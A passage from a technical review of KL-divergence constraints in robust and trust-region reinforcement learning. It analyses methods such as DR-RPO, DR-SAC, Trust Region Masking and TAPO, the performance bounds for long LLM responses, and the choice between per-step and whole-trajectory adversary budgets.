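2. Working backwards from the end of the run, cap the estimated values of the next states at m. Fit the capped values to the features by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, using the data from earlier episodes. The coefficients estimate the average capped value under each of the d distributions.
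3. For each distribution, search for the m that maximises its coefficient minus ρm. The maximum is that distribution's worst-case value.
4. Average these worst-case values with the weights of each state and action. Add the reward and a bonus that is larger for features the agent has rarely seen. This gives the new Q.
5. Set V(s) to the policy's average Q minus its KL from the reference divided by η, and use it in the regression for the step before.

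A second version replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty of σ per unit of total variation. The worst case is then E₀[min(V(s′), σ)], so the cap is known and step 3 is unnecessary. The adversary moves all the probability away from next states worth more than σ and none from the others. On the ramp, where success is worth 1, it makes failure certain at σ = 0.5 and does nothing when σ exceeds 1. With a KL penalty, it would change the probabilities gradually as the penalty coefficient decreased.

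The theorem bounds DR-RPO's average shortfall over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

d²H²/(κ√K),

times a logarithm that includes the size of the action set. The constant κ measures exploration: under every policy and at every step, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ must be at least κ, where φ is the vector of weights. Gu and colleagues quote the rate as d²H²/√K, the same as for a robust method that always takes the best-looking action. But since the weights sum to 1, κ cannot exceed 1/d, so the bound is at least of order d³H²/√K.

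The exploration condition is demanding. If each state-action pair has its own feature, a policy that always takes the ramp never activates the lift's feature, so κ is zero. The condition therefore assumes away most of the difficulty of robust learning when important states are hard to reach under the nominal dynamics.

The theorem also measures the shortfall against the best policy for the joint objective. That policy's robust return can be below the best possible robust return by up to b times the total KL that the unpenalised robust policy needs. In Gu and colleagues' main simulation, with 16 actions, three steps, a uniform reference and η = 100, this gap is at most 3 log(16)/100, or 0.083, compared with a maximum return of 2 per run, so the policy penalty is close to negligible.

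### KL as a step size

Li and colleagues use a divergence between policies without making it part of the objective. Their method, robust policy mirror descent, measures the divergence from the current policy, as mirror descent does in the nominal problem. With KL as the divergence, the update is

new(a|s) ∝ old(a|s) · exp(ηQ_rob(s,a)),

where Q_rob is the old policy's action value under its worst-case dynamics.

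A moving reference changes only the path to the robust optimum. In the stairs example with c = 0.5 and η = 10, each update multiplies the odds of taking the stairs by 1.6. After 20 updates from a 50/50 policy, the robot takes the ramp about once in 12,000 runs. A fixed reference changes the solution itself, and with the same η the robot would keep taking the ramp 38.5% of the time.

The analysis has to deal with an adversary that responds to each new policy. Li and colleagues prove that in a robust MDP the performance difference identity becomes an inequality. Written with rewards in place of their costs, it is

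J_rob(new) − J_rob(old) ≥ E Σₜ γᵗ A_rob(sₜ,aₜ).

Here A_rob is the old policy's robust advantage, and the average is over runs of the new policy under its own worst-case dynamics. The same terms cancel along a run as in the original identity. The result is an inequality because Q_rob already assumes the worst next state for the old policy's values, so the expected next-state value under the new dynamics can only be equal or higher. An update whose expected robust advantage is nonnegative in every state therefore cannot lower the robust return.

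The usual proof of convergence to the optimum needs more than this, because it requires the identity to hold with equality when comparing the current policy with the best one. Li and colleagues give a three-state example where equality fails. The current policy takes a high-penalty action in one state, so the adversary sends it there. The best policy takes a low-penalty action in that state, so the adversary sends it elsewhere. The formula averages over the states the best policy now visits, which exclude the one where it improves on the current policy, so the predicted gain is zero although the real gain is positive.

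Their method still converges quickly. For finite MDPs with a separate uncertainty set for each state and action, it comes within ε of the robust optimum in O(log(1/ε)) iterations when step sizes increase linearly. Each halving of the error therefore takes about the same number of further updates. The result holds for any Bregman divergence, such as KL or squared Euclidean distance, as long as every policy is within a bounded distance of the initial one. A uniform initial policy satisfies this for KL, since no policy is more than log(number of actions) away.

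The KL limit on the policy weakens as the step sizes grow, but the guarantee of a robust solution does not depend on this limit. The fast rate also requires exact robust values. When the learner estimates these values by interacting with the nominal environment, the error falls at the fast rate only until it reaches the level of the estimation noise. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

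### Which part produces the robustness

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment with this approach in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They started from Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO). Each MPO update shifts the current policy towards high-value actions but limits the step by keeping the average KL below a threshold. They then added a permanent entropy regulariser and a worst case over the dynamics. They proved that the corresponding robust Bellman update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to a single value function for any fixed policy.

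Mankowitz and colleagues used an uncertainty set of three simulator variants, such as three pole lengths for a cart that balances a pole, rather than a KL ball. The agent acted only in the nominal simulator, but when it updated its values, it computed the next state under each variant and used the lowest value. They tested the agent on three more variants not used in training, which for the balancing task had poles of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres. They ran each experiment five times, with 30,000 episodes per run.

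With the entropy regulariser in both agents, the robust agent did better than the non-robust one in all nine simulated control domains. It also did better in a harder task, turning cubes smaller than the nominal one with a simulated robotic hand. The same pattern held when neither agent had the regulariser. Adding the regulariser to the robust agent helped only sometimes, and then only slightly. These comparisons separate the effects of the two parts well, and they indicate that most of the improvement came from the treatment of the dynamics.

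The robust agent received extra information, since it saw next states from three additional variants of the simulator. A third agent, which averaged over the variants instead of taking the minimum, beat the non-robust agent in every domain except one, but did not outperform the robust agent. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes just from seeing the variants. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the non-robust agent remained far behind even with many more, and more varied, samples. The method needs an extra simulator step per variant for each transition. Larger sets of variants gave similar results, so they used three to limit computation.

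Gu and colleagues also found little benefit from the policy penalty in their experiments. They trained for 100 episodes on a problem with five states, then altered the transitions until the best first action was the opposite of the best one in training. DR-RPO performed better than three non-robust methods, especially with large changes. But it only equaled or slightly outperformed DR-LSVI-UCB, a robust method without the policy penalty, and this comparison isolates the penalty's effect. The two methods were also about equally robust under large changes in a task of deciding when to exercise a stock option, where prices rose with probability 0.5 in training and between 0.15 and 0.85 in testing.

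When Gu and colleagues weakened the policy penalty by raising η, performance in the altered environments improved. A better reference policy also helped, mostly when ρ was small. In one test, the reference policy always started with the action that is best in the altered environment. DR-RPO can never choose an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability, so it had to start with the same action, and the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of the test environment.

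### A KL set for continuous control

*DR-SAC* combines a KL uncertainty set with the entropy bonus of soft actor-critic (SAC). The algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. For finite action sets, the paper proves that exact robust updates never lower a policy's robust value and converge to the optimum. The proof does not cover the experiments, which use continuous actions and neural networks.

The logarithm of an average in the KL formula is again hard to estimate from single samples, and a continuous dataset almost never contains the same state and action twice. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates samples similar to its training data, to produce next states. Searching for the best multiplier at every state and action is also hard in practice, so DR-SAC uses one network to predict it. Every multiplier gives a lower bound on the worst case,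 so a poor prediction can only make the value more pessimistic.

The uncertainty set depends on the VAE, because the adversary can only reweight next states that the VAE generates. Most of the simulators in the experiments are deterministic, so a KL set around a perfect model would contain no other dynamics. The adversary can therefore change the dynamics mainly because the VAE's samples vary, and the same radius allows more change when they vary more. An appendix bounds the loss from an inaccurate model, but with γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the bound is uninformative because it contains a factor of at least e²⁰⁰.

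The experiments trained each algorithm on a million transitions per task and averaged rewards over 50 test episodes. The main results against SAC were:

- In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, DR-SAC scored 240 when engine power changed by 20%, while all the other algorithms scored below 180. With power reduced by 30%, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC.
- In Pendulum, it did 35% better than SAC when the pendulum's length changed by 20%.
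- In HalfCheetah, a running robot, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50%, while SAC fell below 5,950.

The paper's headline factor of 9.8 comes from a single setting where SAC's score had probably fallen to about 25 or less, and dividing by such a small number exaggerates the difference. The gap on HalfCheetah is about 6%. Some tests also added noise to the observations, which the theory doesn't cover because it isn't a change in the transitions.

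SAC and DR-SAC both keep the entropy term, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the adversary. The only other difference is that SAC learns from recorded next states and DR-SAC from next states generated by a VAE. The ablations do not include DR-SAC with a radius of zero, which would separate the effect of the adversary from that of the VAE. They also do not remove the entropy bonus from DR-SAC, so they do not measure its contribution. The paper selects each radius by searching for the best robustness, apparently on the same perturbations it reports, so the gains are probably larger than a designer would get without knowing how the environment will change.

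The comparison with RFQI, an earlier robust algorithm, is harder to interpret. RFQI starts from a different base method and measures its uncertainty set in total variation rather than KL, yet both were run with the same numerical radius, which was 0.75 in Cartpole. By Pinsker's inequality, an adversary limited to a KL radius of 0.75 can move at most 0.61 of the probability, while RFQI's adversary could move up to 0.75.

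Training times show what the adversary costs.

| Task | KL radius | SAC, minutes | DR-SAC, minutes | RFQI, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | not reported |
| Cartpole | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 93 |
| LunarLander | 0.25 | 16 | 36 | 238 |
| Reacher | 0.2 | 13 | 32 | 159 |

DR-SAC takes 2.0 to 2.8 times as long to train as SAC. Most of the time it saves comes from predicting the multiplier instead of searching for it separately for every state and action. With separate searches, training on Pendulum took 260 minutes, and the resulting policy was no more robust under small and moderate changes.

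## Whether the divergence is limited per step, on average or over the whole trajectory

A KL limit of 0.1 nats can be tight or loose, depending on whether it applies to each step or to the whole run. In the earlier ten-step delivery, where each step succeeds with probability 0.9, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 nats at every step can lower the success rate from 0.349 to 0.051. If the limit is 0.1 nats for the whole run, the adversary can lower it only to 0.150. With 1 nat for the whole run, ten times the per-step radius, the adversary can make failure certain, which takes only 0.429 nats.

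A single budget of 1 nat for the whole trajectory is more dangerous than a radius of 0.1 nats at each of ten steps, because the adversary can choose at which steps to use it. By the chain rule, a step's divergence counts toward the trajectory's total only in the runs that reach that step. To make failure certain, the adversary lowers the first step's success rate only from 0.9 to 0.846, a divergence of 0.014 nats. At the tenth step it lowers the success rate to zero, a divergence of 2.303 nats, but only 6% of its runs get that far.

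A policy limit can likewise apply to the largest KL in any state, to the average over the states that the old policy visits, or to the total over a trajectory. These three quantities can differ by orders of magnitude for language models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens.

### Why the improvement bound grows with the square of the length

The TRPO bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², where 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. For a response of T tokens without discounting, the factor becomes T². To see why, suppose each response gets a single reward between 0 and 1. Let the context be the prompt plus the tokens so far. Let δ be the largest KL(old||new), and ε the largest total variation distance, between the old and new next-token distributions in any context.

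As in the TRPO proof, the error at position t is at most twice the product of the new policy's largest expected advantage and the drift, where the drift is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over contexts. The expected advantage is at most 2ε in size and the drift is at most (t−1)ε, so the errors over all positions add up to at most 2T(T−1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most T(T−1)δ.

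One factor of T comes from the number of positions where the surrogate can be wrong, and the other from the drift that has accumulated by each position.

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bound is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, with rewards between 0 and 1. They then derive smaller bounds by using a different estimate of the drift.

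| Limit on the drift at position t | Growth with length | Error bound at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (t−1)ε | T² | 1,677 |
| (t−1)ε, but never above 1 | T, once the cap applies | 113.8 |
| √((t−1)δ/2) | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| √(sequence KL/2), with a sequence KL of 0.01 | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation over whole responses, taken as 0.05 | T | 4.1 |

The third row uses the chain rule, which bounds the KL between the two context distributions by (t−1)δ. By Pinsker's inequality, the bound on the drift then grows as √(t−1). The fourth row uses the sequence KL, which is the expected sum of the token divergences over the response. A context is the beginning of a response, so its distribution cannot drift further than that of the whole response. The resulting "mixed" bound is 2T√(δ × sequence KL). The last row also assumes that ε is 0.005, below the 0.0071 that Pinsker's inequality allows.

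An update is proven to improve the policy only if the surrogate gain exceeds the error bound. No policy can gain more than 1, so a bound of 8.2 or 4.1 is still useless. Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long tasks, but their numerical example does not support this.

Much smaller divergences would be necessary. With a sequence KL of 0.01, the mixed KL bound falls below 1 only if the maximum is below about 0.0000015 nats per token. No pair of policies can satisfy both conditions, because 0.01 nats over 4,096 tokens averages about 0.0000024 per token, and the maximum can't be below the average. The bound in the third row falls below 1 when the maximum is below about 0.0000029 nats. Even then, the gain predicted by the surrogate has to be larger than the bound.

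### What a small average leaves open

All of these bounds contain the maximum divergence, which a limit on the average does not control. Li, Liu and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose one context occurs with probability p under the old policy, and the two policies differ by 1 nat there and agree everywhere else. The maximum is then 1 while the sequence KL is p, which can be arbitrarily small, so no function of the sequence KL can bound the maximum.

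Their conclusion that controlling only the average divergence is provably insufficient is stronger than their proof supports. In their example, both policies reach the rare context with the same probability, so the surrogate has no error. The expected reward can also change by at most p. A large divergence in a rare context makes the bounds large but does not by itself make the update harmful.

The mixed bound also becomes small if the sequence KL is small enough, whatever the maximum is. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the error is at most 4T√(sequence KL/2). At 4,096 tokens, this bound is below 1 only if the sequence KL is below about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. That is too small to achieve in practice, but a guarantee does exist without a limit on the maximum, which affects only the guarantee's size.

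### Discarding whole responses

Li, Liu and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking (TRM), which discards any response that contains a token with too large a divergence. They designed it for the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The same mismatch destabilised training in experiments by Qi and colleagues. It can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks process a token and therefore the token's probability.

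PPO's clipping handles such jumps badly. Suppose a token's probability is 0.001 in the generating software and 0.9 in the training software, so the ratio is 900. If the advantage is negative, PPO does not clip the ratio, because ordinarily a bad action that has become more likely needs a strong correction. The gradient from this token is then 900 times its normal size, although the cause is a numerical accident. (The paper gives this example with the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

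TRM works as follows.

1. Store the old policy's full next-token distributions while it generates the responses.
2. During training, compute KL(old||new) over the whole vocabulary at every token.
3. Discard a response if its largest KL exceeds δ. A second version uses the average KL over the response, and a third applies both tests.
4. Add up the gradients of the remaining responses and divide by the original batch size, so that a discarded response counts as zero.

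Li, Liu and colleagues object to masking single tokens because it changes which gradients enter the update but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. They acknowledge that masking whole responses, as TRM does, has the same limitation. TRM discards nothing if the divergence is within δ in every context that the old policy can reach. If the divergence exceeds δ in any of those contexts, the error bound for δ no longer applies, and masking cannot restore it. Masking can still reveal that the divergence exceeds δ, and it removes the responses that add the most noise to the gradient.

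To check the condition, they recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%. This threshold is much too lenient, since a single rejected response shows that the divergence exceeds δ somewhere.

A separate result avoids the condition by subtracting the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. The true gain is at least the masked surrogate gain minus the sum of an error bound for the accepted responses, the rejection rate, and the total variation distance between the two response distributions. If 30% of responses are rejected, the masked surrogate gain must exceed 0.3 for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

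Masking on the maximum also rejects long responses more often. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding δ, TRM accepts about 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens, 66% of those with 4,096, and 14% of those with 20,000. Difficult problems often need long chains of reasoning, so the mask would tend to remove the responses that matter most for learning to solve them. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the maximum with an average of |ratio − 1| over the response, though this gives a weaker guarantee.

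In the TRM experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with the same ratios unclipped. TRM stabilised training when it limited either the maximum divergence to 0.05 nats or the average to 0.001 nats. When these thresholds were doubled to 0.1 and 0.002, neither limit stabilised training alone, but the two together did.

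These results support masking as a practical method but not the theory's emphasis on the maximum, because the average test stabilised training equally well. With a maximum divergence of 0.05 nats, the worst-case bounds for 4,096 tokens are about 2,600, which is too large to explain the stability. The evidence comes from one model and one small benchmark.

### Weighting each token by what came before it

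Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to correct for the same drift in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*. The surrogate weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The exact gradient also includes the corresponding ratio for the probability of reaching the token's context. In a language model, exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each context, so the full weight at token t is the product of all the token ratios up to and including t.

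This product is exact but very noisy. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the product of t ratios has variance exp(tσ²) − 1, which is about 6 × 10¹⁷ at σ = 0.1 and 4,096 tokens. Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO) therefore uses the geometric mean of the ratios (the t-th root of their product), whose variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

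Taking the root removes most of the correction along with the noise. If every ratio is 1.001, the exact weight at token 4,096 is 60, but the geometric mean is 1.001. TAPO's weights therefore stay close to 1 even when the distribution over contexts has changed a lot.

Clipping probably has the larger effect. Cai and colleagues shrink the clipping range roughly as 1/√t, where t is the number of tokens so far, because an average of more independent terms varies less. The range starts at 0.2 either side of 1, is about 0.02 after 100 tokens, and ends at 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above. On samples from the old policy, the expected logarithm of the geometric mean of the new-to-old probability ratios is minus the average KL(old||new) per token. For responses with a negative advantage, the lower limit therefore roughly caps the average divergence at 0.0003 nats per token. Over 20,000 tokens, the longest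 response they allowed, that is 6 nats, 600 times the sequence KL in the previous calculations.

TAPO was compared with ten other methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, trained separately on mathematics and programming. The scores below are percentages, each averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | What its ratio covers | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Single token | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| GSPO | Whole response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
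| DPPO | Single token | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Single token | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| TAPO | Response so far | 41.0 | 58.6 |

TAPO's headline improvement of 48% is relative to GRPO on mathematics. RIPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, comes within half a point of TAPO on mathematics and slightly exceeds it on two of the four benchmarks, without correcting for the earlier tokens. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that token-level methods fail because they ignore the drift.

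In the ablations, training with the exact product was highly unstable, so the theoretically correct weight is unusable at this length. With the geometric mean, a limit that suits a single token does not suit an average over thousands of them. A fixed clipping range of 0.2 made training unstable, apparently because the limit was too loose for later tokens. With a fixed range of 0.0003 to 0.0004, the policy lost its variety quickly and improved slowly.

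### Ruling out a large loss

If the aim is only to rule out a large loss, the surrogate and its errors can be left out. The expected reward is an average over complete responses of a reward between 0 and 1, so Pinsker's inequality limits its change directly:

|J(new) − J(old)| ≤ √(sequence KL/2).

With a sequence KL of 0.01, the expected reward changes by at most 0.071, regardless of response length. A longer response must stay closer to the old policy at each token, on average, to have the same sequence KL.

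The assumption behind the figure of 1,677, a maximum of 0.0001 nats at each of 4,096 tokens, also limits the sequence KL to 0.41, so the expected reward can fall by at most 0.45. The classical bound is so much larger because it adds up a possible error at every position without using the fact that the reward for the whole response is at most 1, while the simpler argument compares the complete responses once.

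This guarantee needs no maximum over contexts, which nobody can measure in a large model. The sequence KL is an average under the old policy, so it can be estimated from the responses already collected for training. But the guarantee does not show whether the reward has gone up or down, and it covers only one update at a time, so ten successive updates with a sequence KL of 0.01 each could in principle lose 0.71 in reward. Still, a limit on damage is often what a designer wants from a trust region, and it requires far less than a proof of improvement.

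### One budget for the adversary

Robust MDPs usually give the adversary a separate radius at each step, as rectangular sets require. In control theory, *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) instead places one KL constraint on the noise over the whole run. The economists Hansen and Sargent also used a single limit on total divergence over time, with later divergences discounted, to represent decision-makers who doubt their own model.

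A single budget links the adversary's choices at different steps, so it is not rectangular. It is still easy to solve in one important case. Suppose the policy always takes the same action in a given state and the rewards are undiscounted. All the randomness in a run then comes from the transitions, so an adversary who can change them at each step can produce any tilt of the trajectory distribution. If it pays b per nat, the Gibbs formula applies to whole trajectories:

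min over P of { E_P[R] + b KL(trajectories under P || trajectories under P₀) } = −b log E₀[exp(−R/b)],

where R is the total return and P₀ the nominal dynamics. The right-hand side is the entropic risk of the total return. For a budget of r nats, the Lagrangian argument for a single reward carries over with one multiplier for the whole run, so a designer can solve an ordinary risk-sensitive problem for each value of b and then pick the best. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* makes the same connection for an infinite horizon, when the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state.

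*Risk-Sensitive Control, Single Controller Games and Linear Programming* (Borkar, 2023) describes the long-run version with a KL penalty as a game in which the adversary chooses the actual transition probabilities and is penalized for their divergence from the nominal ones. The real controller affects only the payoffs, through the cost of its action and the nominal probabilities from which the divergence is measured. This structure allows the problem to be written as a linear program, even though the risk-sensitive cost is not linear.

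Borkar also points out an advantage of entropic risk over simply adding a multiple of the variance to the expected cost. With a variance term, a plan that is best at the start may no longer be best halfway through. Entropic risk avoids this as long as b stays the same. But a controller that re-solved the problem halfway through with a new budget of r nats would generally get a different b, and could change its plan.

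The drawback of a single budget is that it allows the concentration seen in the ten-step delivery. Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, illustrate this with an aircraft whose controller faces uncertain wind. Under one budget, the worst case may be normal wind throughout the flight except for a single, physically absurd gust. A designer who protects against this gust gives up performance for no benefit. Falconi et al. argue for a separate radius at each step, because modelling errors usually come from approximations that affect every step.

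They solve this problem exactly for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the costs are quadratic. The solution is again a risk-sensitive controller, but with a different multiplier for each step. Finding the multipliers is a convex problem, so their algorithm adjusts one at a time until the values converge. This took a minute in a simulation with about 100 steps.

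In that simulation, a cart balances a pole while crossing a stretch of cobblestones. The radius was 0.2 nats per step on the cobblestones and 0.001 elsewhere, plus an allowance that grew with the size of the state. The single-budget controller had the same total budget. Falconi and colleagues tested both controllers and an ordinary LQG controller on the nominal system and on three altered ones.

| Controller | Cost, nominal system | Average cost, altered system 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
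|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LQG | 41 | 1,010,000 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 5,050,000 |
| One budget for the run | 729 | 1,420 | 1,040 | 944 |
| Radius at each step | 384 | 1,020 | 785 | 646 |

On every altered system, the per-step controller had a lower cost than the single-budget controller in all 1,000 trials. The single-budget controller's cost was between 1.23 and 1.59 times as high.

This comparison is uneven because any adversary that respects every per-step radius also respects their total, so the single budget covers a larger set of environments. Its controller therefore has to be more cautious about the worst case, and a smaller single budget might have performed as well as the separate radii. The per-step controller's cost on the nominal system was also more than nine times that of ordinary LQG. The altered systems exceeded the per-step limits at some steps, so the good results on them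 are empirical and do not follow from the guarantee.

A per-step radius makes sense when the designer knows roughly how wrong the model could be at each step, as with a weather forecast that gets less reliable with time. A trajectory budget is better for a fault that could occur at any time but is unlikely to occur throughout the run. In the delivery example, a budget of 0.1 nats for the whole run gives a milder worst case than 0.1 nats at every step, because the adversary cannot change the model by that much at all ten steps.

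### When whole-run risk and step-by-step risk differ

The recursion for the penalised robust MDP computes a risk at each step, while the formula for a single budget uses the risk of the total return. The two risks are equal when rewards are undiscounted and the policy is deterministic, but they differ if either condition fails.

With discounting, the penalty per nat of divergence shrinks along with the rewards under the recursive criterion, but stays at b in the entropic risk of the total return. A controller that uses the entropic risk of the total return so becomes less cautious as the run goes on. In the earlier choice between the ramp and the stairs, with b = 0.5, the ramp has a risk-adjusted value of 0.753 and the stairs 0.8, so the robot takes the stairs. Once the discount factor has fallen to 0.1, the ramp is worth 0.089 and the stairs 0.080, so the robot takes the ramp. The best action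 therefore depends on how much time has passed, whereas under the recursive criterion the robot takes the stairs both times.

Random policies break the equality because the entropic risk of the return covers all the randomness in the run, including the policy's own. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. An adversary limited to the dynamics cannot change anything, since each action's outcome is certain under the nominal model, so the robust value is 0.5. At b = 1, the entropic risk of the return is 0.380, which corresponds to an adversary that can also bias the coin.

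The recursion of Zhang and colleagues avoids this because its risk measure covers only the transitions. Its value is at least as high as the entropic risk of the total return, which is still a valid lower bound but unnecessarily pessimistic.

### An agent that assumes good luck

The Gibbs formula also has an optimistic form. An agent that can choose any distribution over whole trajectories, with a penalty of b per nat of KL divergence from a reference distribution, multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/b), where R is the return. This makes it risk-seeking, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest returns, regardless of how they came about.

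The same tilt appears in control as inference, which treats choosing actions as statistical inference. The designer imagines observing that the run went well, with a probability proportional to exp(R/b), and infers which trajectory probably led to that observation. This inference does not distinguish between runs that went well because of good decisions and runs that went well because of luck.

Suppose the robot can make a sure delivery worth 0.5 or try a shortcut that earns 1 but works only one time in ten. Its reference policy picks each with probability 0.5, and b = 0.1. If the tilt covers the whole trajectory, the shortcut has a value of 0.770 and the robot takes it 94% of the time. The inferred probability that the shortcut works is 0.9996, but it still works only one time in ten, so the robot's expected return is about 0.125.

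If the dynamics stay fixed, the agent can tilt only its action probabilities. The shortcut has its true average value of 0.1, the robot takes it 1.8% of the time, and the robot's expected return is 0.493. In a longer problem, the recursion is the combined Bellman equation without its adversary. It takes an ordinary average over next states and applies the Gibbs formula only to the actions.

Some problems allow the full tilt without optimism. In Todorov's linearly solvable MDPs, the controller chooses the distribution over next states directly and pays a KL penalty for changing it from the uncontrolled dynamics. The controller can therefore actually move probability towards good states, and the optimality equation becomes linear in exp(V/b). Kappen's path integral control similarly requires that the controls act through the same channels as the noise and that their cost depends on the size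 of the noise.

Text generation avoids the problem because its transitions are deterministic, so tilting the distribution over whole responses changes only the policy. If the model calls a search engine or talks to a user, the replies are random. The whole-trajectory formula would then favour responses that succeed only if the reply happens to be helpful, unless the designer keeps the reply probabilities fixed.

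## Whether a KL limit on the policy protects against changed dynamics

By the chain rule, limiting the policy's divergence does not limit how much the transitions can change. But it does limit how differently two policies can perform in the same environment, whatever its dynamics. A trained policy that stays very close to its reference in every state can perform only slightly worse than the reference, even on a ramp that the simulator modeled inaccurately.

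### A floor relative to the reference

The performance difference identity requires both policies to act under the same dynamics, but these need not be the dynamics of training. Let Q(s,a) be the reference policy's action value in the changed environment. The trained policy's expected advantage in state s is

Σₐ (new(a|s) − ref(a|s)) Q(s,a).

With rewards between 0 and 1, Q lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The sum is therefore at most e/(1−γ) in size, where e is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Adding up the steps with discounting brings in another factor of 1/(1−γ):

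|J(new) − J(ref)| ≤ e/(1−γ)².

This bound does not involve the nominal dynamics or require a radius. It also covers transitions that have zero probability in the simulator, such as the lift fire.

The shared randomness in the TRPO proof gives a tighter bound. The two runs can earn different rewards only once they have chosen different actions, and the discounted sum of the probabilities that they have done so by each step is at most e/((1−γ)(1−γ+γe)). The difference in return equals this bound when the reference policy earns 1 at every step and the trained policy has probability e, at each step, of making a mistake after which it earns nothing.

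With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. Pinsker's inequality then gives the following limits.

| Largest KL in any state | Largest e | Simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 22.4 | 7.4 |

Longer tasks are harder. With γ = 0.99 and a KL of 0.01, even the sharper bound is 88 out of a possible 100.

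The same bounds apply under the nominal dynamics, so a policy that can lose at most 0.66 in a new environment can also gain at most 0.66 from training. A KL limit tight enough to give a useful lower bound on performance therefore allows little improvement.

The floor is also low if the reference performs poorly under the changed dynamics. Suppose the reference takes the ramp in 95% of runs and the lift in the rest, and the ramp's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The reference then earns 0.125. A policy within a total variation distance of 0.05 can earn at most 0.15, although always taking the lift would earn 0.6. The guarantee is useful mainly when someone has already tested the reference in the real environment, as with an established treatment policy in a hospital. It is weaker for trust-region methods because the reference changes at every update, so the guarantee compares only one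 policy with the next.

### An average KL does not carry over

The bound needs the largest divergence in any state, but most methods limit an average, which depends on the dynamics.

Suppose a robot's trained policy matches the reference policy everywhere except in one corridor, which accounts for one in 10,000 visits during training. In the corridor, the trained policy always takes an action that the reference takes with probability 0.0067, so KL(new||ref) there is 5 nats. The average KL in training is 0.0005 nats. If new dynamics lead the robot to the corridor half the time, the average rises to 2.5 nats, although neither policy has changed. Suppose also that each run has one decision, and that in the corridor this action earns 0 while the alternatives earn 1. The trained policy's expected reward is then 0.0001 below the reference's under the training dynamics and 0.497 below it under the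 new dynamics.

Such a policy can arise by accident, because updates for common states can alter a shared neural network's behaviour in the corridor.

A limit on how far the dynamics can change would help, but only partly. If a single transition leads to the corridor with probability 0.0001, raising that probability to one half requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. An adversary limited to 0.1 nats can still raise it to 2.3%, which brings the average policy KL to 0.11, more than 200 times its value in training. In general, the average can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio of new to old visit frequencies, which the designer rarely knows.

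Solving the KL-penalized problem exactly limits the policy's KL from the reference in every state, however rare. The optimal policy in each state is an exponential tilt of the reference, and if the penalty is b per nat, its KL there is at most 1/(8b²(1−γ)²). With γ = 0.9 and b = 350, that bound is about 0.0001. But a neural network policy is only an approximate solution, and its errors are probably largest where it has the least data.

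### The argument from entropy

An entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, argue that this bonus protects against some changes in the dynamics as well as in the reward. The intuition is that a randomised policy learns several ways to do a task, and some of them still work after the environment changes.

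Their theorem concerns runs of T steps with strictly positive rewards. Write J_ent for the expected reward plus the policy's entropy at each step, with a coefficient of 1. The learner trains on a transformed reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + entropy of the next state given s and a.

The theorem states that

min over P of J_ent(π; P, r) ≥ exp( J_ent(π; P₀, r̄) + log T ).

The minimum is over dynamics P for which the expected sum, over the steps of a run, of

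log Σ P₀(s′|s,a)/P(s′|s,a)

is at most ε. The inner sum covers all actions and all next states (for continuous spaces it is an integral).

The proof turns a change in the dynamics into a change in the reward.

1. Write the expected return under P as an average under P₀, weighting each run by the ratio of its probabilities under the two.
2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so each weight becomes a sum of terms log(P/P₀), one per transition. These terms act like reductions in reward.
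3. Use the same inequality to replace the logarithm of the total reward with log T plus the average of log r over the steps.
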